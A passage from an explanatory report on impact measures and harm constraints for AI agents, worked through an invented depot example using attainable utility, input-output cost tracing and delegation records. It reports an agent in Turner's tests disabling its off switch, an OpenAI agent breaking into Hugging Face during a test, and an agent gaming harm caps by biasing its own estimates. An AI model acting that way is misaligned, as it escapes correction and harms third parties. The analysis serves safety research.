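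R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R(s, a) is now the reward for the real task. Dividing by the sum of the scores for doing nothing stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

The auxiliary goals don't have to describe anything that people value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. In one of these worlds, a person was pacing in the direct path to the goal. An ordinary agent bumped into the person, but the agent with the penalty avoided the collision, although nobody had told it that people matter. The penalty can thus prevent harms that a list might miss, at least when the agent would do the harm itself.

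### A penalty for squeezing the contractor

Suppose the delivery company gives its scheduling agent three auxiliary goals. Each entry in the table is the best score the agent could achieve on one of those goals after taking a given action.

| Auxiliary goal (invented scores) | Do nothing | Squeeze the contractor | Reorganise the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the lorries unloaded by 8 a.m. | 10 | 10 | 10 |
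| Deliver every parcel by noon | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Get an extra lorry at short notice | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total change, P | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| P divided by 30 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

The top row contains the workers' entire loss, and it adds nothing to the penalty. The lorries are still empty by 8 a.m. because the workers now unload them without pay. Pressuring the contractor incurs a small penalty only because the company loses out if an annoyed contractor is less willing to help in an emergency.

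Reorganising the routes has twice the penalty because it makes the deliveries faster. The agent's two options score

80 − 0.067λ for squeezing and 20 − 0.133λ for reorganising,

so squeezing is better at every λ. Above 1,200, the agent does nothing at all.

This also affects how the company should set λ. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious method of starting with a penalty so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a single step down could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. At this depot, the agent's first action as λ fell below 1,200 would be to squeeze the contractor.

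If the penalty counted only losses of ability, as relative reachability does, reorganising would have no penalty, and the agent would choose it once λ exceeded 900 to keep its access to an extra lorry. If the contractor would still provide one at the lower price, squeezing would have no penalty either, and no λ would change the agent's choice.

Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise gains as well as losses. If an agent expects its owners to switch it off, disabling the off switch leaves it with more options than doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their tests, the version that counted only losses did disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues note, however, that penalising all differences makes it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

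The example depends on the choice of goals. If one goal were to get every warehouse worker home on time, the measure might detect the unpaid unloading. Even then, the penalty could be small, because the scores are calculated as if the agent will pursue only that goal after the price cut, which it could do by restoring the old price. Relative reachability has a similar weakness. In its strictest form, which ignores how long it takes to reach a state, it penalises only irreversible changes. If the agent can undo the price cut at any time, the penalty may be close to 0 while the workers lose 30 every day.

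### Separate agents and sub-agents

An agent can also cause changes by creating another agent, called a sub-agent, or by persuading a person to act for it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews which impact measures this affects. It calls a measure indexical if it depends on what the agent itself can do. Relative reachability and attainable utility are both indexical, so neither directly counts what a separate agent can do.

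| Measure | What it penalises | Effect of a separate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in facts about the world | None, since it doesn't matter who caused the change |
| Relative reachability | Losses in what the agent can reach | No direct effect, but it can be weakened if the agent gains power |
| Attainable utility | Losses and gains in what the agent can achieve | The limit on losses still works, but the limit on gains may not |

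A limit on gains is meant to stop an agent from becoming too powerful, but the penalty may leave out the new powers of a sub-agent that acts independently, because they are not the agent's own. If the agent controls the sub-agent, Naiff and Goel treat the sub-agent's actions as the agent's. A limit on losses does not have this gap, because creating a sub-agent does not hide a loss in what the agent itself can do. Its weakness is that a sufficiently powerful agent could change a great deal and still be able to reach the same states as before.

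The first row does not hold for every baseline. Under stepwise inaction without rollouts, whatever a separate agent does later is already part of the default, as the contractor's decision was on Thursday, so a measure of facts about the world would miss it too.

The scheduling agent didn't create the contractor and doesn't control it, but the same gap in the definition matters because the measure covers only the agent's abilities, and someone else makes the decision that does the harm. The limit on losses still works, but it applies only to the agent's losses, so it does little for the drivers.

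### Whose loss does the penalty measure?

Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding negative externalities. They added that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They expected side effects to be bad on average because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want, and side effects disturb it.

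That argument works better for vases than for payments. Breaking a vase hurts its owner and helps nobody, but a price cut helps one party and hurts another. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to whether it is good, and it doesn't show who is harmed.

Suppose an impact measure avoids the indexical problem by adding up the changes in everyone's position, counting gains and losses alike. The table leaves out the company's own cost of making each change.

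| Outcome (invented figures, per day) | Company | Contractor | Drivers | Workers | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workers bear the whole cost | +100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| The drivers bear the whole cost | +100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| The cost spreads as in the original example | +100 | −20 | −50 | −30 | 200 |
| The company gives the drivers a raise | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 | 200 |

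All four outcomes have the same score, even though the loss falls entirely on the people the company wanted to protect in the first row and entirely on third parties in the second. In the last row, money moves in the opposite direction. Counting only losses doesn't distinguish the outcomes either, because each then scores 100.

This measure would still do some good. Reorganising the routes takes nothing from anyone else, so if the penalty counts only losses, the agent prefers reorganising to squeezing the contractor once λ exceeds 0.6. The charge on every dollar taken from the contractor has the same threshold, but the penalty works without anyone predicting that the contractor would be the victim. At λ above 0.7, the penalty would also rule out cutting the workers' pay, even without a rule against it. But the company would have to measure the losses of everyone its agent might affect, including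 drivers whose pay it never sees and workers whose loss is unpaid time.

Attainable utility needs no such records, because the agent can estimate its own options, but this biases the measure in favour of the company. A loss of 50 to the company counts as an impact because it leaves the agent 50 less to spend on its auxiliary goals, while the same loss to the drivers may not change the agent's options at all. When a loss has to fall on someone, the penalty can therefore give the agent a reason to pass it to outsiders.

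Turner acknowledged a version of this problem in a comment on Krakovna's post, writing that if an agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, the damage will never affect its calculation of what it can achieve. He mainly wanted to stop AI systems from gaining catastrophic amounts of power, and he thought this might not require describing what people value. He thought such a description would be needed to handle side effects, such as when an agent chooses between running over cats and pigeons. Krakovna hoped to keep such descriptions to a minimum but agreed that impact measures probably needed them.

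*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism, observing that attainable utility preservation, and a related method based on the agent's ability to complete future tasks, protect "the agent's own options". The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds could lose control over their surroundings without the assistant losing any of its own. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) addressed this gap by rewarding an agent for the future prospects of others, a move from measuring change towards weighing people's welfare. They also point out that an agent penalised for negative change might still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it.

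### Impact measures since 2025

Most of the early experiments used grid worlds small enough for a computer to work out what the agent could do from every square. That calculation is impractical for an office agent that writes emails and negotiates contracts. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by testing finished systems.

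Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents. They identify three limits of the original method: it requires the agent's best achievable score on every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to set λ, and it offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple safety checks or anything else that gives an action a score. The penalty for action a in state s is

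Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus λΔ.

After each action, the system adjusts λ by

η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the loss from that action, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of loss that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.1, and each action either causes a full loss or none. A bad action raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005, so one bad action balances nineteen good ones, which is a rate of 5%. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate stays within the target if a high enough λ reliably prevents losses. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record unethical choices, the method greatly reduced violations while preserving the agent's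 reward.

This approach could detect the depot harm if the company added an overseer that predicts the drivers' pay. If that overseer scored the squeeze at −50 and doing nothing at 0, the squeeze would incur a penalty of 50 from that overseer alone. But someone would first have to think of the drivers, and the main attraction of an impact measure was that nobody had to. Adjusting λ has the same limitation. If nobody records unpaid unloading as a loss, the system counts each day of it as a success and lowers the penalty.

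Other recent designs keep parts of the original idea. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a version of attainable utility preservation one of five ranked objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above doing the task. A low-impact penalty with this priority would stop the scheduling agent from causing a moderate impact to get a large saving, but it would not stop the squeeze if none of the auxiliary goals registered it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only changes for the worse, which would remove the penalty for faster deliveries.

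Choudhury and colleagues also drew on research on side effects, but the penalty they tried on coding agents' favours was narrower. It reduced the harm, although the requesting agents' success fell by 7 percentage points. It detected harm to outsiders because it was tied to the tests of a particular absent team. A general penalty on code changes would also have discouraged the safe favours. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm relative to a reference action, so an action that changes a great deal without hurting anyone incurs no extra penalty.

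For the depot, a general impact measure therefore protects best against large or irreversible damage that nobody foresaw, such as an agent deleting the contractor's booking records. It is poorly suited to a small, reversible loss that moves from one group to another. The company could make the measure more sensitive by including the drivers' pay and the workers' hours, but it would then need to decide how to trace changes in either back to the agent.

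## Can a constraint follow a cost to the people who finally bear it?

Before the company can count the drivers' and workers' losses against its agent, it has to work out how much of each loss came from the price cut. Economists do something similar when they trace the pollution behind a product through all the firms that helped make it. The model below uses their arithmetic, but it is an illustration, not an established way to constrain AI agents.

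### Tracing the 100 through the depot

The calculation has five steps.

1. List the parties that the cost could reach. Here they are the contractor, its drivers and the warehouse workers.
2. Record each party's direct burden, d. The contractor's is 100 and the others' are 0.
3. Estimate what share of its burden each party passes to each other party. These shares form a matrix, P.
4. Calculate b, the total that reaches each party, whether from the agent or from someone else.
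5. Multiply each party's total by the share that it keeps.

In the original example, P looks like this.

| Share passed on by | To contractor | To drivers | To workers | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Drivers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Workers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

What reaches a party is its direct burden plus everything that the others pass to it, so

b = d + Pᵀb.

Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. The swap is needed because each row of P lists what a party sends, while b adds up what a party receives. The solution is 100 for the contractor, 50 for the drivers and 30 for the workers. The contractor keeps a fifth of its 100, and the drivers and workers keep all of theirs, so the final burdens are 20, 50 and 30.

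The amounts in b add up to 180 because the 80 that the contractor passes on counts once when it reaches the contractor and again when it reaches someone else. Only the final burdens can be added. They sum to the direct burden, here 100, as long as every dollar that leaves one party arrives at another.

The equation becomes more useful when costs travel in a circle. Suppose the workers push 20% of what reaches them back to the contractor, perhaps by leaving the last lorry of the day for it to unload. Then

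contractor's total = 100 + 0.2 × workers' total, and workers' total = 0.3 × contractor's total.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the contractor 100 / 0.94, or about 106.4. About 53.2 of that reaches the drivers and 31.9 reaches the workers, who keep 80% of their share. The final burdens are about 21.3 for the contractor, 53.2 for the drivers and 25.5 for the workers, which still sum to 100. By resisting, the workers reduce their own burden by about 4.5, most of which shifts to the drivers.

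For any number of parties, the solution is

b = (I − Pᵀ)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. This works unless the cost can circulate forever among parties that keep none of it.

### How one estimate changes the verdict

Suppose the company forbids its agent from costing the workers more than 20 a day. How to choose the limit is a separate question, but any limit will show how sensitive the verdict is.

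| Assumption (invented figures, per day) | Contractor | Drivers | Workers | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 50 | 30 | No |
| Workers push back 20% | 21.3 | 53.2 | 25.5 | No |
| Workers push back, and the contractor passes them 15% instead of 30% | 36.1 | 51.5 | 12.4 | Yes |
| Workers push back, and the contractor passes the drivers 25% instead of 50% | 47.9 | 26.6 | 25.5 | No |

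Halving the share of the cost that the contractor passes to the workers changes the verdict from breach to compliance. The workers' loss stays the same if the share passed to the drivers is halved, though that matters a great deal to the drivers. A company that wants to protect its workers should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the share passed to them. When the workers push back, the verdict changes at a share of about 24%, so a manager who knows only that the share is between 15% and 30% cannot tell whether the agent has complied.

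The third row also relies on the model's assumption that a party bears any cost it doesn't pass on, so when the workers' share fell by 15 percentage points, the contractor absorbed the difference. If the contractor took the money from its drivers instead, the drivers would lose 67 and the contractor only 20.6. In both cases, the workers would lose 12.4 and the agent would pass.

### Input-output economics and carbon footprints

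The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of calculation in the 1930s to study how industries depend on one another. Owen (2026), in *Consumption-based accounts for the UK, 1990 to 2023*, explains how researchers at the University of Leeds use it to estimate Britain's carbon footprint for the government. Let x be the output of each industry, y what final customers buy, and A the matrix of inputs that each industry needs from the others per pound of output. Output has to cover both the industries' needs and the customers', so

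x = Ax + y, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹y.

The matrix (I − A)⁻¹, called the Leontief inverse, adds up every round of purchases, much as (I − Pᵀ)⁻¹ adds up every round of passing a cost on. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per pound then gives the emissions from producing what the customers bought.

Suppose households buy £100 of cars. Making £1 of cars takes 40p of steel, and making £1 of steel takes 20p of steel. The steelworks must then produce £50 of steel, £40 for the car factory and £10 for its own use. If the steelworks emits 2 kg of carbon dioxide per £1 of output and the car factory emits 0.1 kg, they emit 100 kg and 10 kg respectively, or 110 kg in total.

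A production-based account assigns 100 kg to the steelworks and 10 kg to the car factory, while a consumption-based account assigns all 110 kg to the households. If the steelworks moved abroad and the car factory imported the same steel, the country's production-based total would fall to 10 kg, but its consumption-based total would stay at 110 kg.

The real British figures diverge in a similar way. Emissions within the country fell by about half between 1990 and 2023, to roughly 384 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to the energy department's *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* (DESNZ, 2026). Owen puts emissions from everything the country consumed in 2023 at 699 million tonnes, only 24% less than in 1990. Imports accounted for 34% of this footprint in 1990 and 61% in 2022, according to Owen, Killian and Hoekstra's *The UK’s hidden carbon footprint*.

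Imports don't explain the whole gap, because the footprint also includes international flights and shipping. The gap also doesn't show that climate rules drove factories abroad. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) suggests that Britain's shift from manufacturing to services made it more dependent on imports. But it notes that leakage cannot make the footprint look smaller than it is, since the footprint includes overseas production for British customers. A harm constraint based on final burdens would have the same advantage over the depot's rule.

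These accounts depend on estimates too. British statistics record how much each industry spends on imports, but not where in the world the goods come from, so the Leeds researchers fill the gap with international trade databases. Their first footprint estimate for 2022 was surprisingly high given how the economy had performed. Owen and colleagues suspected that the database was relying on trade patterns and prices from before the pandemic. When they switched to a database with actual figures for the later years, the estimate did not jump in the same way. But Owen's estimates since 2007 are very close to those from two databases that the British model does not use, so the method's results are not arbitrary.

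Carbon accounting supports the arithmetic better than it supports the depot's matrix. Owen's coefficients come mostly from recorded purchases, while the depot's would describe how people react to losing money, and no statistical office collects data on that.

The two calculations also differ in whom they identify. Carbon accountants trace emissions to the people whose spending led to them, who are often not the people climate change hurts most. The depot calculation traces a loss to the people who suffer it. It shows that the workers bear 30, but not who is responsible for that loss.

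### Dividing responsibility along a chain

Several schemes try to assign responsibility more fairly than by simply choosing between producers and consumers. *Towards a unified carbon accounting landscape* describes income-based accounting, which assigns emissions to those who earn money along the supply chain. Assigning the depot's 100 to whoever gained from it would put it back on the delivery company.

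Another approach keeps consumption-based accounting but corrects its incentives. Dietzenbacher, Cazcarro and Arto (2020), in *Towards a more effective climate policy on international trade*, point out that a country can lower its production-based emissions total by importing something it could have made more cleanly at home. Consumption-based accounting removes this loophole, but a country then gets no credit for cleaning up its export industries. The paper proposes giving a country a credit if its trade reduces global emissions by more than the average country's does, and a penalty if it reduces them by less.

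The adjustments were mostly small across the 41 countries and regions studied. In 2009, China's penalty was 129 million tonnes, about 2% of its consumption-based emissions, and the United States' was 72 million tonnes, about 1%. Dietzenbacher and colleagues add that policymakers could multiply all the credits and penalties by any number, because they sum to zero. The accounts can therefore show who deserves a penalty, but its size remains a political choice.

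Another problem is that firms calculating their own footprints can count the same emissions more than once. If a steelworks, a car factory and a car buyer each report everything upstream of them, they count the same tonne of carbon three times. In *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007) look for a way to divide each tonne among all the parties without overlaps or gaps.

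Such a division can go wrong, as a formula that researchers proposed in 2004 shows. Firms A, B and C form a supply chain and emit 50, 30 and 20 units. The formula adds up emissions along the chain and then scales the totals so that they sum to 100. A fourth firm, D, then joins the chain as an agent for C, but emits nothing and adds no value.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own emissions | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
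| Emissions added up along the chain | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Responsibility without D | 22 | 35 | 43 | – |
| Responsibility with D | 15 | 24 | 30 | 30 |

A's responsibility has fallen by almost a third, although production has not changed. An optimiser that had to keep its share of responsibility low would have a reason to add empty companies to the chain. A formula avoids this if each firm keeps responsibility in proportion to the value it adds, because D, which adds no value, then passes all of it on.

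*A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Gallego and Lenzen, 2005) extends the division of responsibility to workers and investors, according to their contribution to production. That may be sensible for pollution, but at the depot it could leave the warehouse workers partly responsible for their own loss.

A more basic objection is that shared responsibility weakens everyone's motive to act. Under product stewardship, everyone who makes, sells or uses a product shares responsibility for its waste, and Lenzen and colleagues cite critics who complained that this left nobody in particular in charge. Exact shares would probably help, as Lenzen and colleagues think, because a firm can ignore a general duty more easily than a number.

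In the depot case, dividing responsibility is most useful after the harm has happened, when the company and the contractor could each owe the workers 15. The same division would be a bad way to set the agent's penalty in advance, because counting only half of the indirect harm makes squeezing the contractor more attractive. Shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, but two agents who are each deciding whether to set off the same harm can both count it in full.

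### Why the shares are hard to estimate

The depot manager would have to estimate P without seeing the contractor's books, and the tariff dispute shows that even well-informed estimates can differ widely. She could use a range instead of a single figure. If the contractor might pass 15% to 45% of the cost on to the workers, they would lose between 15 and 45 a day in the original example, and a cautious company would act on the higher number.

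Even a correct estimate of the workers' share may hold only for a cut of a particular size. Suppose the contractor can absorb 20 a day and passes anything beyond that to the drivers and workers in the usual proportions. A cut of 100 then costs the workers 30, as before, but a cut of 20 costs them nothing. An agent that began with a cut of 20 and saw no harm might conclude that the workers' share was zero. But a second cut of 20 would cost them 7.50, as would each further cut of 20 until the total reached 100.

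Parties may also respond differently because the constraint exists. If the contractor learns that the company monitors its workers' hours, it may bring in temporary staff to unload the lorries unpaid at the end of their shifts. The temporary staff are not on the list of parties, so the calculation leaves out their loss. The contractor might also protect itself by warning that it would pass any price cut straight on to the warehouse workers. That would push the workers' estimated burden over the limit and block the cut, whether or not the contractor meant it.

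Carbon accounting offers little help with such reactions. *Environmental footprints*, a chapter in a handbook on input-output analysis, notes that researchers have used footprints almost entirely to study the past. A constraint has to be based on predictions of what people will do, including how they will respond to the constraint itself.

#### Harms that change size

The final burdens sum to 100 only if a cost stays the same size as it moves. Suppose the unloading that saves the contractor 30 costs the workers 45, because it makes them miss the last cheap bus home. The final burdens are then 20, 50 and 45, a total of 115. The model can handle this if one records the contractor's saving and the workers' cost separately. But the company can then no longer detect mistakes by checking that the total is 100.

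Some harms don't convert into dollars, so the company may need separate accounts for money, hours and injuries. The British researchers similarly use the same economic tables to calculate both the greenhouse gases and the weight of raw materials behind what people buy. The level of detail that suits one account may not suit another. The trade database that improved the emissions estimates put all mining into a single sector, which made the estimate of raw materials far too high until the researchers split the sector into four. Likewise, a table with one row for "labour" would show that the depot's drivers and workers lost 80 in total, but not how much of that loss fell on the people the rule protects.

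#### Where to stop

The 50 that falls on the drivers also affects other people, since the drivers' families spend less and the café near the depot sells fewer breakfasts. Someone has to decide where to stop tracing the cost, and the model treats the last party counted as if it passed nothing on. If the company stops at the contractor, the calculation assigns 100 to the contractor and 0 to the workers, so the constraint again counts only direct harm.

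Within a loop, it is reasonable to stop tracing a cost when the amounts become small. In the version where the workers push back, 6 returns to the contractor in the first round and 0.36 in the second, so ignoring the later rounds changes little. Stopping at small amounts is riskier when a cost spreads across many people. If 60 workers share the 30, each loses 50 cents a day, and a rule that excluded losses under a dollar per person would exclude the entire cost.

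A company with several agents also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If one agent logs the 100 it took from the contractor and another logs the 80 that the contractor passed on, the logs add up to 180 when the actual loss is 100. The International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Slicing the Economy to Identify Supply-Chain Impacts* describes the same problem with corporate carbon footprints, and reports that some scientists would calculate footprints only for goods sold to consumers. The equivalent for the depot would be to add up only the loss each party is left with.

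#### Estimates from the agent itself

The scheduling agent is a natural choice to estimate P because it knows more about the contractor than the manager does, but it also gains from a low estimate. Squeezing the contractor nets 80, and reorganising the routes nets only 20. With a limit of 20 on the workers' loss, the agent gains 60 a day if it puts the workers' share at 19% instead of 30%. It could reach the lower figure without lying, by looking harder for evidence that the contractor has money to spare.

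An honest agent with unbiased estimates can still go wrong if it has many options. Suppose it could squeeze any one of ten contractors, all of which would pass 30% to the workers, and each estimate has a 10% chance of coming out below the limit by mistake. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The agent would then choose that contractor, because the estimates suggest it can be squeezed without breaking the rule. The company can reduce the problem by having someone else make the estimates and later comparing them with what happened to the workers' hours. The company also needs to check something that the contractor and the agent cannot easily rewrite, since resource shuffling in California showed that contracts can change while the power plants run as before.

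### Records when agents delegate

Following a cost to the people who bear it becomes harder when an agent hands work to other agents, which hand parts of it to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for such chains. If agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C, A usually cannot watch C directly, so B would check C's work and send A a digitally signed report. A would have to trust B's checking, which an independent body could certify.

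Liability follows the same links. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C. B can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues worry that responsibility would still fade in a long chain, so they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

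A firebreak before the price cut would help at the depot because either the scheduling agent would have to ask the manager, or the company would have to accept liability for whatever the contractor did next. The rest of the proposal mostly protects the people who assign tasks. An example of a signed report in the paper contains a quality score and the computing time used. The depot's version might accurately record that every parcel arrived and that costs fell by 100.

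The procedure for disputes has the same gap. In the proposed contracts, a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. The delivery company gained from the price cut, so it has no reason to challenge the task. The drivers and warehouse workers have a reason, but they are not parties to the contract. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the wider problem, writing that today's AI systems do not take human welfare or long-term social externalities into account when they delegate to people.

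Darapaneni and colleagues come closer to what is needed with "decision–action lineage", an auditable record that runs from the data an agent used, through its decision and action, to the effect. It includes an entry each time one agent hands over to another. Recording the effect matters because a log that ended with the action would show the lower payment to the contractor but not the unloading.

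The table sets out what burden tracing would add to an ordinary record of the depot's chain.

| Link | Ordinary record | What burden tracing also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to scheduling agent | The target of 100 and the rule | Whose losses the agent considered, its estimate of each share, and where the estimate came from |
| Agent to contractor | The new price and the contractor's acceptance | Which services the contractor provided before, and which it plans to stop |
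| Contractor to drivers | Shifts and pay | The same figures from before the price cut |
| Contractor to warehouse workers | Nothing, because they have no contract | Hours spent unloading, reported by the workers |

The last row matters most for the rule, but it is also the least likely to exist. Nobody assigned the unloading to the workers as a task, so a system that records only delegated tasks would leave it out.

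People who suffer a loss must also be able to find out whose agent caused it. *Who Owns This Agent?* explains that the evidence is usually split between the victim and the company that hosts the underlying model. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account it belongs to. The company can log each input and output with its time, session and account, but it doesn't see what the agent did in the outside world. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in 2026, each company investigated separately, and the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

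The paper proposes that an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive text where the agent will read it. The model's host then searches its logs for that text within a short period and identifies the account. This could help the contractor if it were negotiating with an agent whose owner it didn't know. It would do little for the drivers, who never deal with the agent and see only that their employer has cut their pay. To trace the cut to the agent, they would also need the contractor's records.

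The contractor may have good reasons not to share this information. Tomašev and colleagues note that a firm may not want its client to know who its suppliers are, and they suggest that a trusted service could confirm facts without revealing the underlying data. At the depot, such a service could confirm that the drivers' total pay had fallen by 50 a day after the price cut, without showing the delivery company anyone's pay slip. Whether the price cut caused the fall would still depend on what the contractor would have paid the drivers otherwise.

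## How should a constraint limit harm when everyone affected counts?

As long as the price cut stands, limiting the loss of 30 that the company traced to its warehouse workers only moves that loss elsewhere. If the company forbids the contractor to hand the unloading back and the 30 comes out of the drivers' pay instead, the drivers lose 80 rather than 50, and other people still lose 100 in total.

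To stop its agent from shifting harm onto third parties, a company has to limit the losses of everyone the agent affects, so it also has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's.

### Two caps on the running example

So far the agent has used a single method to save the whole 100. Suppose it can also mix methods, with costs in proportion. Each dollar taken from the contractor costs the company 20 cents, and each dollar saved on the routes costs it 80 cents. If the agent takes x from the contractor and saves the rest on the routes, the company's net gain is

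100 − 0.2x − 0.8(100 − x) = 20 + 0.6x.

The contractor bears 0.2x, the drivers 0.5x and the workers 0.3x.

One possible rule caps the total burden on other people at 40. Together they lose a dollar for every dollar the agent takes, so x can be at most 40, and the company nets 20 + 24 = 44. Another rule caps each group's loss at 25. The drivers reach that limit first, when 0.5x = 25, so x can be at most 50, and the company nets 20 + 30 = 50.

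| Rule (invented figures, per day) | Taken from contractor | Contractor loses | Drivers lose | Workers lose | Company nets | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 80 | −20 |
| Total burden at most 40 | 40 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 44 | 4 |
| No group loses more than 25 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| No loss through the contractor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

All three outside groups do better under the total cap, and the company does better by 6 under the group cap. That ranking depends on the two numbers the company chose. A more fundamental difference between the caps appears when the loss falls on different people. If the contractor may not hand back the unloading, the drivers bear 80% of any cut. The total cap still allows a cut of 40, so the drivers' loss rises from 20 to 32. The group cap stops the drivers' loss at 25, which limits the cut to 31.25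 and reduces the company's net gain to 38.75.

But the group cap is easier to game. Suppose someone divides the drivers into a day shift and a night shift, each bearing a quarter of the original cut. The workers, who bear 30%, now reach the limit first, so the agent can take 83.3 from the contractor. The drivers together lose 41.7 and the company nets 70, although nobody's job has changed. An agent could get a similar result by splitting the haulage among several contractors. A total cap prevents this, so the company might reasonably use both.

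### Adding up the losses

Suppose the contractor has one owner and five drivers, and the depot has 60 workers. The full price cut then costs the owner $20 a day, each driver $10 and each worker 50 cents. Adding up the losses counts one driver's loss as much as the losses of 20 workers. Under a rule that puts the worst-off first, the agent compares plans only by the position of whoever ends up worst off, and chooses the plan where that position is best. A per-person cap sets a loss that nobody may exceed. A cap of $5 a day would stop the agent at a quarter of the full cut, when the owner reaches the limit, even though the owner may well be the richest of the 66 people.

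#### Many small harms and one grave harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use their definition of harm to measure how much one person is harmed, then ask how to combine these measurements across people. Simply adding up harms gives different answers from adding up welfare. A hospital that killed a healthy passer-by for his organs could save five patients and raise total welfare. But if each person's default is their present health, taking the organs harms one person, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

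A sum still lets enough small harms outweigh a grave one. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross claims that most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. Giving many people a headache seems worse than exposing each of them to a small risk of death, since people readily drive to a shop for headache pills. Yet exposing them all to that risk seems worse than the single death, because it kills five people on average, so the ranking is circular.

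Beckers and colleagues reply that each comparison involves a different risk. People are used to driving and treat its danger as almost zero. The comparison with the single death involves a poisonous gas, which is new and frightening, so people give its risk too much weight. Beckers and colleagues represent this by multiplying each harm by a weight w(p) instead of its probability p.

This may explain what people think, but an agent that copied it could do a lot of damage. In another of their examples, a driverless car that travels at the speed limit has a fatal accident once in a million trips, and slowing down by a fifth halves the risk. Setting w to zero for such small probabilities favours the faster car, which most buyers in the example want. Over ten million trips, the faster cars would kill about ten people and the slower ones about five.

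Beckers and colleagues also suggest considering who bears the harm. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they are chosen at random. They therefore sum the individual harms and add a fixed penalty, α, if the average harm in at least one listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. A group can be a single person, which may explain why one death seems worse than any number of headaches.

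At the depot, the 66 people lose an average of about $1.50, while the drivers lose $10 each. With β at 5, the price cut would incur the penalty. Someone has to list the groups in advance, although Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people, which would cover the drivers automatically. But the penalty is fixed, so once the drivers' loss has triggered it, taking another dollar from them counts no more against the agent than taking it from anyone else.

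#### Agents that care about others

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put the choice of aggregation into the agent's reward. The agent collects its ordinary reward, multiplied by a coefficient α₁, as it works. When it finishes, it also receives

γ · α₂ · F(s′),

where s′ is the state in which it leaves the world and F measures how well others can expect to do from there. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much this counts, and γ discounts the future slightly.

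A small test compared three versions of F. Agents took turns playing with a doll, and the first decided where to leave it for the others. When F was the others' average prospects, the first agent left the doll close to most of them. When F was the prospects of whoever would do worst, it left the doll where the longest walk any of them faced would be shorter. The third version counted losses compared with the starting position but ignored gains. The agent left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of the others worse off.

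In another test, two agents each needed the only key to a factory to finish a task. The table shows the rewards when both acted at the same time and α₁ was 1.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key adds 1 to the first agent's loss and takes 90 off the second's, so the first agent returns it once it gives the second's loss a weight above 1/90. Letting the second agent use the key first adds 8 to the first agent's loss and takes 8 off the second's, so it requires a weight above 1. A very small weight prevents almost all the harm when the considerate option adds little to the agent's own loss. At the depot that option adds much more, so the agent must give outsiders' losses a weight above 0.6 to choose it.

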